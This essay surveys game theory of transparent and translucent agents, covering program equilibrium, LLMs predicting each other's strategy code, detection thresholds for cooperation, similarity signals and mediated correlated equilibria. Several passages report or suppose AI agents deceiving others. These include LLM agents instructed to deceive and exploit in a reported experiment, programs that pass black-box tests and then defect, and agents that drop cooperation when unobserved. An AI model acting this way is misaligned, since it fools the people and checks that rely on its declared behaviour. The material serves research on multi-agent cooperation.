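People wrote nearly all the programs in this literature by hand. Language models can now write such programs and read each other's, without a formal proof system. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of other agents' code, to get a practical form of program equilibrium. An approximate interpreter makes a prediction that can be wrong, so it doesn't give the protection that DupocBot gets from a sound proof.

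Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how accurate such forecasts are. They collected 239 Python strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and asked models to read each one and predict whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. They ran the code to get the correct answers. To check that models weren't just recognising famous strategies by name, the researchers removed the comments and masked the class names in one version, and replaced all the names with meaningless strings in another.

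| Model | Original code | Class names masked | All names replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 88.0% | 84.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 82.6% | 84.2% | 83.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3, reasoning step by step | 86.3% | 87.6% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1, reasoning step by step | 85.1% | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Mistral Small, reasoning step by step | 79.7% | 80.1% | 73.9% |

Models did much better when they reasoned step by step. Without that reasoning, Mistral Small scored only 40.2% on the original code. Models also did worse on strategies that randomise. The models all date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better. But nobody had written the strategies to fool a reader, and an agent with something to hide might choose code that models misread. For a question this simple, running the program takes less compute and is more reliable than asking a model to read it.

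In a second experiment, agents based on the model Kimi K2 wrote programs to play against each other in ten independent runs of ten stages each. At each stage, an agent could study its opponent's previous program and the results so far, then write a new program to play ten rounds. Some agents were told simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deception or exploitation, and some to deceive where it helped. They played the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins, and when one player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other loses 2 points.

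The deceptive agents tried most often to exploit their opponents but didn't substantially outscore them. One deceptive agent wrote a program that simulated its opponent's reply to each possible move before choosing its own. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then used the average payoffs to model which type of agent would spread. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff maximisers took over from every starting mix.

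These results give little evidence about whether language models can sustain cooperation in a single round, as CliqueBot and DupocBot do. The players met ten times within each stage, so a program could reward or punish what the other had just done without reading its code. The agents seem to have discovered this. Their programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma they settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then repeats the opponent's last move.

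## Translucency: how likely detection must be

The programs in the previous section read each other's full text, but players can cooperate in a single round with much less information about each other. According to the argument from translucency, Rose may do better by handing over her cap if Bill has some chance of noticing that she means to keep it and would then keep his own. The philosopher David Gauthier called a player transparent if its intentions are completely visible to others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nobody thinks people are fully transparent, but that they often predict each other well enough to count as translucent. The intentions of firms and countries may be even easier to detect, because they may have to deliberate publicly before they act.

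### Gauthier's inequality

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier compared two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer chooses whichever action has the higher payoff at the time, so it always defects in a Prisoner's Dilemma. A constrained maximizer cooperates with partners it believes to be constrained maximizers and defects against everyone else. Gauthier scaled the payoffs so that an agent gets 1 for exploiting a cooperator, *u*″ if both cooperate, *u*′ if both defect, and 0 if it cooperates with a defector.

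Three probabilities decide which disposition does better:

- *p* is the probability that two constrained maximizers recognise each other and so cooperate.
- *q* is the probability that a constrained maximizer mistakes a straightforward one for its own kind and gives it the chance to exploit.
- *r* is the share of constrained maximizers in the population.

In every other case both agents defect and get *u*′. A constrained maximizer meets its own kind with probability *r*, and then gains *u*″ − *u*′ with probability *p*. It meets a straightforward maximizer with probability 1 − *r*, and then loses *u*′ with probability *q*. A straightforward maximizer gains only when it meets a constrained one that misjudges it. The expected payoffs are therefore:

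constrained: *u*′ + *rp*(*u*″ − *u*′) − (1 − *r*)*qu*′

straightforward: *u*′ + *rq*(1 − *u*′)

The first is higher if

*p*/*q* > (1 − *u*′)/(*u*″ − *u*′) + (1 − *r*)*u*′ / [*r*(*u*″ − *u*′)]

The first term on the right is the ratio of the gain from exploiting a partner to the gain from cooperating. The second reflects the loss from being too trusting, which grows as constrained maximizers become rarer. If *u*′ = 1/3 and *u*″ = 2/3, the first term is 2 and the second is 1/*r* − 1, so *p*/*q* must exceed 1 + 1/*r*.

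The cap game is a little more favourable. Adding 1 to each payoff and dividing by 4 puts them on Gauthier's scale, with *u*′ = 1/4 and *u*″ = 3/4. The ratio must then exceed 1 + 1/(2*r*).

| Share of constrained maximizers | *p*/*q* must exceed, with *u*′ = 1/3 and *u*″ = 2/3 | *p*/*q* must exceed, in the cap game |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | 1.5 |
| 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
| 1/4 | 5 | 3 |
| 1/10 | 11 | 6 |
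| 1/100 | 101 | 51 |

Guessing is never enough. If an agent trusts every partner with the same probability *g*, then *q* is *g* and *p* is *g*², because both sides have to trust. The ratio *p*/*q* is then *g*, which cannot exceed 1. But recognition can be far from perfect and still suffice. Suppose each of two constrained maximizers independently recognises the other with probability 0.9, so that *p* is 0.81. In an evenly split population with Gauthier's example payoffs, constrained maximizers still do better if they misjudge fewer than 27% of the straightforward ones. The result is the same whether they recognise each other from code, reputation or tone of voice.

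### Who makes up the population, and why keep the disposition?

In *Constrained Maximization Reconsidered* (1994), Maarten Franssen pointed out that Gauthier's formula leaves out accidental exploitation, in which one constrained maximizer recognises the other but the other fails to recognise it. If each recognises the other with probability 0.9, independently, this happens in 18% of their meetings. In the example above, leaving it out slightly understates the case for constraint, because the payoffs of 0 and 1 average 1/2, while the formula assigns 1/3.

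Franssen's main objection was that the inequality depends on taking *r* as given. A single newcomer can use it to decide what to do on joining a population whose members follow fixed rules. But if the others are rational, they are also choosing their dispositions, so *r* is not fixed. Franssen concluded that two rational agents would both choose constraint only under very demanding assumptions.

One way to reply is to treat the choice of disposition as a game in itself. Suppose *p* = 0.8 and *q* = 0.2, with Gauthier's example payoffs. If two owners each choose a disposition for their agent, their expected payoffs are:

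| | Other agent constrained | Other agent straightforward |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained | 0.60, 0.60 | 0.27, 0.47 |
| Straightforward | 0.47, 0.27 | 0.33, 0.33 |

Each owner does best to match the other's choice, whether that is constraint or straightforward maximizing. The game is now what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as a stag hunt, rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma. It has two equilibria, one of them better for everyone. An owner should choose constraint if she thinks the probability that the other will choose it is above 1/3, which is also the value of *r* at which the inequality holds for *p*/*q* = 4. Franssen's objection therefore still holds in a weaker form. Translucency can make constraint stable among rational agents, but it doesn't explain how they come to expect it of each other.

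A second objection, which Howard's conditional strategies also faced, is that an agent may gain by going against its disposition when the time comes to act. Suppose Rose and Bill have recognised each other and Bill is about to hand over his cap. Rose's disposition has already led Bill to cooperate, so she would gain by keeping her own cap. Gauthier answered that rationality applies primarily to dispositions, and that an action is rational if it expresses a rational disposition. Derek Parfit, among others, disagreed, arguing that it can be rational to acquire a disposition that later makes one act irrationally.

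The owner of an artificial agent doesn't have to settle this dispute. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) take the point of view of the principals who choose policies for their agents, and note that this avoids the philosophical issues that arise from the agent's own perspective. Rose decides only once, when she chooses the program. The objection then leaves only the practical question of whether her choice binds the agent. If an agent can display a constrained disposition and discard it afterwards, others will misjudge it more often. That raises *q*, and once *q* is high enough, constraint is no longer advantageous.

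### A change of plan that might leak

Gauthier's agents detect what kind of agent they have met, while *Game Theory with Translucent Players* (Halpern and Pass, 2013) studies a player who worries that others will detect a change of plan. In its example, two large firms can each sue the other or refrain. Suing brings a small reward, and being sued brings a heavy penalty. Each firm has to discuss its decision with its board, and the discussion might leak. Suppose the reward is 1 and the penalty 20, and each firm believes that a plan to sue would leak 10% of the time and that the other firm would then sue too. A firm that sued would gain 1 but lose 2 on average, so neither sues. For the firms to refrain, the probability of a leak times the penalty has to exceed the reward. Halpern and Pass remark that two countries might therefore both benefit from spying on each other.

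In ordinary game theory, a player's belief about what others will do stays fixed while she compares her own actions. Halpern and Pass let the belief depend on the action. If Rose intends to play *a*, she also has a belief about what Bill would do if she switched to *a*′, after any chain of reactions has run its course. Playing *a* is rational for her if, for every alternative *a*′:

expected payoff of *a*, given what she expects of Bill if she keeps to *a* ≥ expected payoff of *a*′, given what she expects of Bill if she switches to *a*′

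If she expects Bill to do the same thing either way, the definition reduces to the usual one. Halpern and Pass preferred their definition to an explicit model of leaks because each reaction to a leak might itself leak, and so on without end.

Cooperation in a Prisoner's Dilemma can be rational in this sense, even though defection does better against any fixed action. An action is minimax dominated if its best payoff is worse than another action's worst payoff, and no belief can justify such an action. In the cap game, the best payoff from cooperating is 2 and the worst from defecting is 0, so cooperation is not minimax dominated. Defection is not minimax dominated either, so the theory permits both.

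In other games the test can single out one action. Suppose two players each announce a whole number from 1 to 100. Both receive the smaller number, and whoever announced the larger one gets an extra half. Announcing 1 always brings exactly 1, and announcing anything higher brings at least 1.5, so 1 is minimax dominated. Once both players rule out 1, announcing 2 brings exactly 2 and anything higher brings at least 2.5. Repeating this elimination leaves only 100. Halpern and Pass prove that the actions that survive repeated elimination are exactly those that rational players may choose if they believe that the others would stay rational even after a switch, believe that the others believe this too, and so on.

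This theory sustains fewer outcomes than program equilibrium does. In program equilibrium, a player can write a program that punishes a defector however much this hurts the player, whereas under these assumptions players expect only punishments that are rational for the punisher. The restriction doesn't matter in the cap game, where Bill can rationally punish Rose by keeping his cap.

The condition concerns only what a player believes about detection and the response to it. The argument is easy to apply because nobody has to read or run anything, and the belief may be false. Relying on it is harder, because if Bill counts on Rose's agent to cooperate out of a belief that defection might be detected, he needs to know that the agent holds this belief and will keep it. The agent may stop cooperating once it learns that nobody can see its plans, even if its code has not changed.

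### One chance in three

The main theorem of Halpern and Pass sets no limit on the probability a player assigns to detection, and they leave the case of small probabilities to future work. For a particular game, it is easy to calculate the minimum probability needed to keep a player from changing her plan. Suppose Rose intends to hand over her cap and is sure that Bill will hand over his, which gives her 2. If she switches to keeping hers, he notices with probability α and keeps his too, which leaves her with 0. Otherwise she gets 3. Her expected payoff from switching is therefore 3(1 − α), which is at most 2 if α is at least 1/3.

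*Translucent Players* (Capraro and Halpern, 2016) gives a more general condition. Let β be the probability that Bill would cooperate if Rose did not switch. Cooperating is then worth 3β − 1 to her and defecting is worth 3β(1 − α), so she should cooperate if 3αβ > 1. For a Prisoner's Dilemma in which cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by *c* and raises the other's by *b*, the condition is αβ*b* > *c*.

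| Rose's probability that Bill will cooperate | Detection probability needed in the cap game |
|---|---|
| 100% | 33% |
| 80% | 42% |
| 50% | 67% |
| 33% | 100% |
| Below 33% | No probability is high enough |

Gauthier's inequality gives the same figure. If everyone is a constrained maximizer (*r* = 1) and they always recognise each other (*p* = 1), the cap game requires *q* to be below 2/3, so constrained maximizers must see through a straightforward maximizer more than a third of the time.

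False alarms raise the detection rate needed for cooperation. If Bill wrongly thinks that Rose has switched with probability *f*, her payoff from cooperating falls to 3(1 − *f*) − 1. She should then cooperate only if α − *f* is above 1/3. With false alarms in 10% of cases, Bill has to detect more than 43% of real switches. If he is equally likely to think she has switched whether or not she has, the risk of detection gives her no reason to cooperate.

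Bill also has to notice in time to change his action, because in a single round he can't respond later. And he has to act on what he notices. If he is certain that Rose will cooperate, he may dismiss a fallible sign that she won't as an error, as the follower does in Bagwell's game.

### Why people may cooperate with strangers

Capraro and Halpern use the model to explain why many people cooperate in laboratory games that they play once, anonymously, through computers, where nobody can detect a change of plan. They suggest that people bring beliefs from everyday life, where guilt shows on people's faces and others find out their plans. They cite findings by Gilovich and colleagues that liars overestimate how easily others can detect their lies, and studies in which pictures of watching eyes led people to give more and drop less litter.

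The model accounts for several known patterns. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation rises with its benefit and falls with its cost, as the condition αβ*b* > *c* implies. In a public goods game, each of *N* players can put a dollar into a pool, and each dollar in the pool pays every player a fraction ρ of a dollar. A player who intended to contribute and then withholds saves 1 − ρ, but each of the others may notice and withhold as well. Contributing is rational if αβρ(*N* − 1) > 1 − ρ. If ρ is 1/2, αβ must exceed 1/2 in a group of three, but only 1/10 in a group of eleven. Experiments also find more cooperation in larger groups. When firms compete on price, the model predicts that cooperation is harder with more firms, and experiments find this too.

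The most telling evidence comes from an experiment by Shafir and Tversky, in which about 90% of people defected when they knew the other player's choice, but only 63% did when they didn't. Translucency easily explains the difference, because a player who has already chosen cannot react to the other's change of plan.

Most of the rival theories that Capraro and Halpern consider fail to fit at least one of the patterns. Quantal response equilibrium, for example, assumes that players make random errors and never predicts more than 50% cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, whereas an experiment with a benefit ten times the cost found close to 80%. But a theory by Charness and Rabin, in which people care about total welfare and about whoever is worst off, also fits all the patterns in these games. No one had yet measured how likely people think detection is. Capraro and Halpern expect that several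 causes contribute to cooperation.

This explanation gives little reason to expect artificial agents to cooperate too. If it is right, people in these experiments cooperate because they believe they might be detected, which is false in the laboratory. An agent that correctly estimated its chance of detection in an anonymous encounter as zero would defect. To rely on translucency between programs, their owners need a signal that actually depends on what the programs are.

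### A single number for similarity

Such a signal can be a single number. In the model of Oesterheld and colleagues, each agent learns only a noisy measure of how much the two agents' policies differ. Suppose each owner chooses a threshold, and her agent cooperates if the difference it perceives is no greater than that threshold. Each agent perceives the gap between the two thresholds plus a separate random error between 0 and 1. One of their examples uses the payoffs of the cap game with 1 added to each.

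If both owners choose a threshold of 1, both agents always cooperate and each owner gets 2 in the cap game. Suppose Rose lowers her threshold to 0.9. The gap is now 0.1, so her agent cooperates only if its error is at most 0.8, which happens 80% of the time. Bill's agent, with its threshold still at 1, cooperates 90% of the time. Rose's expected payoff falls from 2 to 3 × 0.9 − 0.8 = 1.9. Her agent defects 20 percentage points more often, and Bill's agent responds by defecting 10 points more often. That response is half as large as the deviation, which is enough to make the deviation unprofitable because the cap game requires only a third.

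Any other common threshold between 0 and 1 is an equilibrium too. At a threshold of 0.5, each agent cooperates half the time and each owner gets 1. If both thresholds are 0 or lower, both agents always defect, which is also an equilibrium.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this kind of signal. With the right measure of difference, the signal can sustain any outcome that two agents could sustain by reading each other's full code. It needs only two values, 0 if both owners have submitted the expected policies and 1 otherwise. Each policy follows the intended outcome if the signal is 0 and punishes the other agent if it is 1.

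The agents need very little access to each other in this construction, but whatever produces the number must distinguish the expected policies from all others. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a mediator that provides the number, or agents that can see that their policies came from the same code base. An owner who relies on the number therefore relies on the mediator's inspection, or on the assumption that a shared code base leads to similar decisions.

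The measures in the folk theorem can also be strange. To sustain a deal in which Rose always cooperates and Bill cooperates only two thirds of the time, the proof uses a measure that counts their different policies as a perfect match and two copies of Rose's policy as different. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore add some natural requirements, including that no policy may count as more similar to a given policy than a copy of that policy does. With these requirements, in symmetric games where payoffs are sums of separate contributions, such as the cap game, both players get the same payoff in any equilibrium that no other equilibrium improves on. A measure that meets the requirements can therefore rule out unequal deals that program equilibrium allows.

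Another experiment tested whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way. In its version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating meant reproducing one complicated mathematical function and defecting meant reproducing another. Mutual cooperation gave each side a payoff of −1, and mutual defection gave each −5. Two networks took turns adjusting to each other. In 26 runs from random starting points, they generally ended in mutual defection, with an average payoff of −5.26, because cooperating with similar policies improves a network's payoff only if its opponent already does the same, and a random network does not.

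In another 28 runs, each network first learned to do well against both copies of itself and randomly generated networks. The networks cooperated almost fully after this pretraining but lost some of that cooperation when they trained against each other. In 26 of these runs, the pair settled on partial cooperation, and the average payoff was about −2.77. Random opponents are easy to tell from copies, so, as Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge, a network trained against them may not learn to recognise an uncooperative opponent that has itself been trained.

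### When a deviation leaves no trace

A signal can carry a lot of information about a program and still do nothing to support cooperation. Duclaux and colleagues show this with their transparency maps, which give each program a belief about the program it faces. They say a player has undetectable deviations if, for every program the player might submit, every belief that program might receive, and every action, some replacement program looks the same to the opponent and takes that action on receiving that belief.

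Suppose both players have undetectable deviations, and each submits one particular program instead of choosing at random among several. The outcomes of program equilibria are then exactly the pure-strategy equilibria of the original game. The proof is short:

1. Take any program equilibrium, and let *a* be the action of Rose's program and *b* the action of Bill's. Let *x* be a best response to *b* in the original game.
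2. By assumption, Rose has a replacement program that looks the same to Bill's program and plays *x* on the belief she receives.
3. If she submits it, Bill's program receives the same belief as before, so it still plays *b*. Her own belief depends only on Bill's program, so it hasn't changed either, and her replacement plays *x*.
4. She could therefore get the payoff of *x* against *b*. Since she was in equilibrium, this can't be more than she gets already, so *a* is also a best response to *b*. The same argument applies to Bill, and *a* and *b* form an equilibrium of the original game.
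5. Conversely, every pure-strategy equilibrium of the original game is still an equilibrium if each player submits a program that always plays its part, just as with two programs that always defect.

In the cap game, this leaves only mutual defection. The signals might reveal each program's author, length and programming language, but none of that helps if a defector can match a cooperator on all three.

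Duclaux and colleagues give black-box testing as an example. Tests can deter Rose only if her program can't tell a test from the real interaction, since otherwise it can pass every test and then defect.

Deviations can all go undetected only if every group of programs that look alike contains at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, the signal can then have at most four values. A signal with more values must expose some deviations, which makes cooperation possible in principle, but the exposed deviations may not be the tempting ones.

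### The threshold experiment

To find out how much transparency cooperation needs, Duclaux and colleagues took the eight programs they had studied at full transparency and adapted them to act on beliefs. Each program adds up the probabilities of the possible opponents with which it would cooperate, and it cooperates if the total reaches a fixed level, called its caution. A program with a total of 0.85 will cooperate at a caution of 0.8 but not at 0.9. Even DupocBot, which is unexploitable when it reads its opponent's real code, can lose in this setting by cooperating with a defector that it misidentifies.

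Beliefs put the most weight on programs that are close to the true one. One family of signals, the behavioural one, measures closeness by counting the opponents against which two programs act differently. The other, the syntactic one, counts the edits needed to turn one program's code into the other's. The level of transparency is the share of the initial uncertainty about the opponent's identity that a signal removes on average:

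transparency = 1 − (uncertainty remaining after the signal) / (uncertainty before it)

Identifying one of eight equally likely programs takes 3 bits of information, so a transparency of 0.48 corresponds to 1.44 bits.

With behavioural signals and a caution of 0.8, every equilibrium is mutual defection at a transparency of 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appears, and every population that Duclaux and colleagues simulated under the replicator dynamic reached it. The table gives the lowest transparency at which full cooperation is possible, in steps of 0.01.

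| Caution | Behavioural signals | Syntactic signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| 0.6 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| 0.7 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| 0.8 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

The jump occurs because the programs are deterministic. Their beliefs shift gradually as transparency rises, but a program's action changes all at once when the total crosses its caution level. At a caution level of 1, cooperation requires full transparency, because any weaker signal leaves some probability on every program, including the one that always defects.

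Mutual defection remains an equilibrium at every level of transparency. Below the threshold, nearly all populations ended in mutual defection. The exceptions occurred in three narrow ranges with behavioural signals, where populations cycled endlessly and mutual cooperation occurred about 20% of the time.

The 0.48 figure is not comparable with the one-in-three chance from the cap game, even though the payoffs are the same. The 0.48 figure measures how well a signal identifies a program among eight, while the one-in-three chance measures how often a switch to defection provokes a response. A signal could remove half of the uncertainty by distinguishing cooperative programs from each other, without helping to expose defectors.

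The thresholds may not carry over to other sets of programs either. Duclaux and colleagues tried three other sets, but only at full transparency. The thresholds also depend on an assumed answer to the open question about proof length that affects DupocBot's results. Under the other answer, high transparency still produces full cooperation, but at higher levels of caution there is no single threshold, because cooperative equilibria also appear in separate ranges at low transparency.

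There are only eight programs, so a player who wants to deviate must pick one of the other seven, none of which was designed to imitate a cooperator. A real owner could write a new program, for example by taking a long cooperative one and changing the one line that determines its final action. A measure that counts edits would treat the two programs as almost identical, so the signal would barely reflect the change that matters most. Against such programs, cooperation might need far more transparency than the table suggests.

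Other programs might need far less transparency. The eight programs in the experiment all behave differently, so each produces a different belief in its opponent, even when transparency is very low. A program could be written to cooperate only when it receives exactly the belief that a copy of itself would produce. Two such programs would cooperate at any transparency above zero, and an owner who switched to another of the available programs would face defection. The eight programs only add up probabilities, so they never use this information.

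Someone deciding whether to rely on a signal should therefore ask how hard it would be to build a defector that produces the same signal as a cooperator. The share of uncertainty that the signal removes doesn't measure that difficulty.

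## Correlated equilibrium: a known rule with hidden draws

So far, players have mostly gained from learning more about the agents they deal with, with exceptions such as the password. But when a mediator coordinates players by sending them private advice, each player needs good evidence about the rule that generates the advice and must not find out what advice the others received.

### Private advice in the game of Chicken

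Suppose Rose and Bill drive towards each other on a narrow road, and each can yield or dare. Rose's payoff comes first:

| | Bill yields | Bill dares |
|---|---|---|
| Rose yields | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| Rose dares | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

This game, called Chicken, has three Nash equilibria. In two of them, one player dares and the other yields. In the third, each player independently yields with probability 2/3. Either choice then earns 4⅔ on average, and the players crash one time in nine.

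*Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) uses these payoffs to show that private advice can do better. A mediator picks one of three outcomes with probability 1/3 each: both yield, only Rose dares, or only Bill dares. The mediator then tells each player only his or her own part.

If Rose is advised to dare, she knows that Bill has been advised to yield, so she gets 7 by obeying and 6 by yielding. If she is advised to yield, Bill is equally likely to have been advised to yield or to dare. She then expects (6 + 2)/2 = 4 by yielding and (7 + 0)/2 = 3.5 by daring. She therefore obeys in both cases, and so does Bill. Each expects (6 + 7 + 2)/3 = 5, which is more than any equal split from mixing the Nash equilibria.

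The mediator's rule is a correlated equilibrium. In general, let *p* be a rule that gives a probability to every combination of actions, *s* the actions of everyone except Rose, and *u* her payoff. The rule is a correlated equilibrium if, for every action *a* that the mediator may recommend to her and every alternative *b*,

sum over all *s* of *p*(*a*, *s*) × [*u*(*a*, *s*) − *u*(*b*, *s*)] ≥ 0

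and the same is true for every other player. These inequalities are the obedience conditions. They mean that a player who sees only her own recommendation, and expects the others to follow theirs, can't gain by doing something else.

In Chicken, yielding instead of daring gains Rose 2 if Bill dares and costs her 1 if he yields. Her two conditions are therefore:

after advice to yield: 2 × P(only Bill dares) ≥ P(both yield)

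after advice to dare: P(only Rose dares) ≥ 2 × P(both dare)

Bill's are the same with the names exchanged. Anyone who has the table of probabilities can check all four by simple arithmetic.

Correlated equilibrium does not require a mediator. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced it with players who observe related events. Forges and Ray (2024) retell an example in a review of the same title, written for the paper's fiftieth anniversary. A device picks A, B or C at random. Rose learns only whether it picked A, and Bill learns only whether it picked C. If Rose dares only on A and Bill only on C, they reproduce the rule above. *Coordination through ambiguous language* (2022) shows that ambiguity can also correlate players' actions when they agree to act on sentences whose meaning is uncertain.

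Advice can't rescue the cap game, because neither player would ever follow a recommendation to hand over a cap.

### What each player must know about the rule

Let *q* be the probability that both players yield, and suppose the other two outcomes in the mediator's rule share the rest equally. Rose's condition after advice to yield becomes 2 × (1 − *q*)/2 ≥ *q*, so *q* can be at most 1/2. Each player's expected payoff is 4.5 + 1.5*q*, so the best such rule has *q* = 1/2 and gives each player 5.25. A formula in Forges and Ray's review confirms that no other correlated equilibrium of this game has a higher total payoff.

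Rose doesn't need to know *q* exactly. If the mediator announces 1/3, she can safely obey as long as she is confident the true figure is no higher than 1/2. Setting *q* = 1/2 leaves no such margin, because daring would be better if the true figure were even slightly higher. The players may therefore prefer to give up a quarter of a point each for a rule that still works when their information is a little wrong.

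Errors about payoffs use up the same margin. With *q* = 1/3, Rose obeys even if daring against a yielding opponent brings her 8 instead of 7, but with *q* = 1/2 any increase would give her a reason to disobey. *A Cryptographic Solution to a Game Theoretic Problem* (Dodis, Halevi and Rabin) uses a version of Chicken in which both players get 4 if both yield and 0 if both dare. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. With probabilities of 1/3, a player advised to yield expects 2.5 from either action, so there is no margin. *Chance-Constrained Correlated Equilibria for Robust Noncooperative Coordination* (2026) addresses uncertain payoffs by requiring recommendations to meet explicit standards of reliability.

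The mediator may sometimes malfunction and recommend a completely random pair of actions. Under the 1/3 rule, obeying remains best in Chicken even if this happens in up to 4/7 of cases. Some other equilibria fail if there is any chance of error. Suppose two players each get 1 if both press a button, and nothing otherwise. A rule that always tells them not to press meets the obedience conditions, because pressing alone gains nothing. But if the mediator might have mistakenly told the other player to press, pressing is better. Kline, Huang and Man (2025), in *Correlated Perfect Equilibrium*, define a stricter equilibrium that excludes such rules. It requires every action that the intended rule recommends to remain a best response under some sequence of ever smaller errors in the mediator's distribution.

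Rose can't learn the joint rule from her own recommendations, however many she collects. All three rules below advise each player to yield two thirds of the time:

| Rule | Both yield | Only Rose dares | Only Bill dares | Both dare | Should players obey? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aumann's rule | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | Yes |
| Separate random draws | 4/9 | 2/9 | 2/9 | 1/9 | Yes, but they are indifferent |
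| Same advice to both | 2/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | No |

Under the last rule, Rose would do best by doing the opposite of what the mediator advises. If it tells her to yield, she knows Bill will yield too, and she gains by daring. If it tells her to dare, a crash is certain unless she yields. To distinguish this rule from Aumann's, she needs evidence about pairs of recommendations. The mediator's code would provide it, and so would Bill's past moves if he always obeyed.

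She may not need to see the full table. If she has a proof that the mediator's rule meets the obedience conditions, she should obey whatever the rule is. The conditions are linear in the probabilities, so if they hold for every rule she considers possible, they also hold for her average over those rules. *Mechanism Design Without Disclosure* (2023) studies similar protocols, in which a designer commits to a hidden rule and runs it in a way that others can verify.

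But a rule can meet the obedience conditions and still be bad for everyone. Dodis and Rabin, in *Cryptography and Game Theory*, point out that some mediators leave players worse off than any Nash equilibrium would. In the game here, suppose the mediator tells both players to dare with probability 1/5, and tells each to dare alone with probability 2/5. Neither gains by disobeying, yet each has an expected payoff of only 3.6. So before agreeing to use a mediator, Rose should also ask for a proof about her expected payoff.

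### What players must not know

Suppose both players can see both recommendations. When the mediator advises both to yield, Rose knows that Bill is about to yield, so she dares. Bill reasons the same way, so neither follows the advice. When everyone can see the advice, each player knows what the others are about to do if they follow it, so players will all follow it only if it is a Nash equilibrium. The mediator can therefore achieve only mixtures of Nash equilibria.

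The players could still toss a public coin to decide who dares, which gives each 4.5 on average. They could also ignore the mediator and draw their own actions, which gives each 4⅔, but only if they can keep those draws secret. Both averages are below the 5 that each player gets under Aumann's rule.

A leak to just one player can eliminate the outcome in which both yield. If Rose can see both recommendations and Bill knows this, she dares whenever he is advised to yield. He still does best to yield, since they would otherwise crash. Under Aumann's rule, she dares and he yields two thirds of the time, and they do the reverse in the remaining third. She gets 5.33 on average and he gets 3.67.

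A partial leak does gradual damage. Suppose each player has a forecast of the other's recommendation that is right with probability *a*, whatever the recommendations are. If Rose's advice is to yield and her forecast is that Bill's is too, she should obey only if

2 × (1 − *q*)/2 × (1 − *a*) ≥ *q* × *a*

which simplifies to *q* ≤ 1 − *a*. (In the other cases she has no new reason to disobey.)

| Accuracy of each player's forecast | Highest probability that both yield | Each player's expected payoff |
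|---|---|---|
| 50% (pure guessing) | 50% | 5.25 |
| 60% | 40% | 5.10 |
| 67% | 33% | 5.00 |
| 75% | 25% | 4.88 |
| 90% | 10% | 4.65 |
| 100% | 0% | 4.50 |

The rule with *q* = 1/2 fails as soon as either forecast is better than a guess. Aumann's rule can still hold when forecasts are right up to two thirds of the time. At 90% accuracy, the players would do better without the mediator, provided their own draws are harder to predict than its advice.

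This arrangement therefore breaks down with better prediction of the draw, even though it benefits from better proof about the rule. Rose can have such proof without being able to predict the draw, because the recommendation is an input to Bill's agent. She can have the agent's code, run it, and prove that it will follow any recommendation it gets, without learning which one it will get. The mediator's rule can be just as open, as long as its seed stays secret.

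From a copy of Bill's agent made before the mediator sends its advice, Rose learns only that the agent obeys, but a copy made afterwards may contain the advice in its memory. Owners who allow inspection should therefore complete it before the draw and then block access until both agents have acted.

### A public rule with a sealed seed

If the seed is secret, the mediator could cheat by publishing Aumann's rule and then choosing whichever outcome favours Bill. Dodis and Rabin emphasise that, to prevent this, the parties should generate the random number jointly so that none of them controls it. They also describe an idealised envelope that hides a value for a time and then reveals it unchanged.

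The digital equivalent is a cryptographic commitment. The sender combines the value with a long random string and publishes a short fingerprint of the result. With realistic computing power, nobody can recover the value from the fingerprint, and the sender can't later find a different value that fits it. A procedure for Aumann's rule could work as follows:

1. Everyone agrees on a public table. Seed 0 means that both yield, 1 that only Bill dares, and 2 that only Rose dares.
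2. Rose, Bill and the mediator each pick 0, 1 or 2 at random and publish it in sealed form.
3. Once all three seals are public, Rose and Bill open theirs. The mediator keeps its own number sealed.
4. The mediator adds the three numbers, divides by 3 and uses the remainder as the seed. It privately tells each player his or her part of the outcome.
5. After both have acted, the mediator opens its number, and everyone repeats the calculation.

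If Rose picked 1, Bill 1 and the mediator 2, the sum is 4 and the remainder is 1, so only Bill should have dared. All three seeds are equally likely if at least one participant picks at random and keeps the number secret until everyone has sealed theirs. Rose can guarantee this herself, even if Bill and the mediator collude. Before play, neither player can calculate the seed without the mediator's number.

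Opening the numbers shows whether the mediator followed the published table and sent each player the right advice. The players don't have to estimate the probabilities from many rounds, because the table and the way the players generated the seed determine those probabilities. If the players can see each other's actions, they can also tell who didn't follow the advice.

But the opened numbers can't show whether the mediator secretly told Bill what Rose's advice was. The mediator has to know the outcome to send the advice, so the players must either trust it to keep the secret or confine it to a device that can't send other messages. The check also comes too late to prevent a crash. It deters cheating only if anyone caught would lose something, such as a deposit or future business.

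Conitzer studies a mediator that announces, after each round, the signal it sent to the leader. Others can then catch her if she disobeys, but some deviations may still be undetectable, so the rule must give her no reason to make those. In one of his examples, the leader's payoff is 1 without any commitment and 6⅓ with such a mediator.

### Drawing the advice without a mediator

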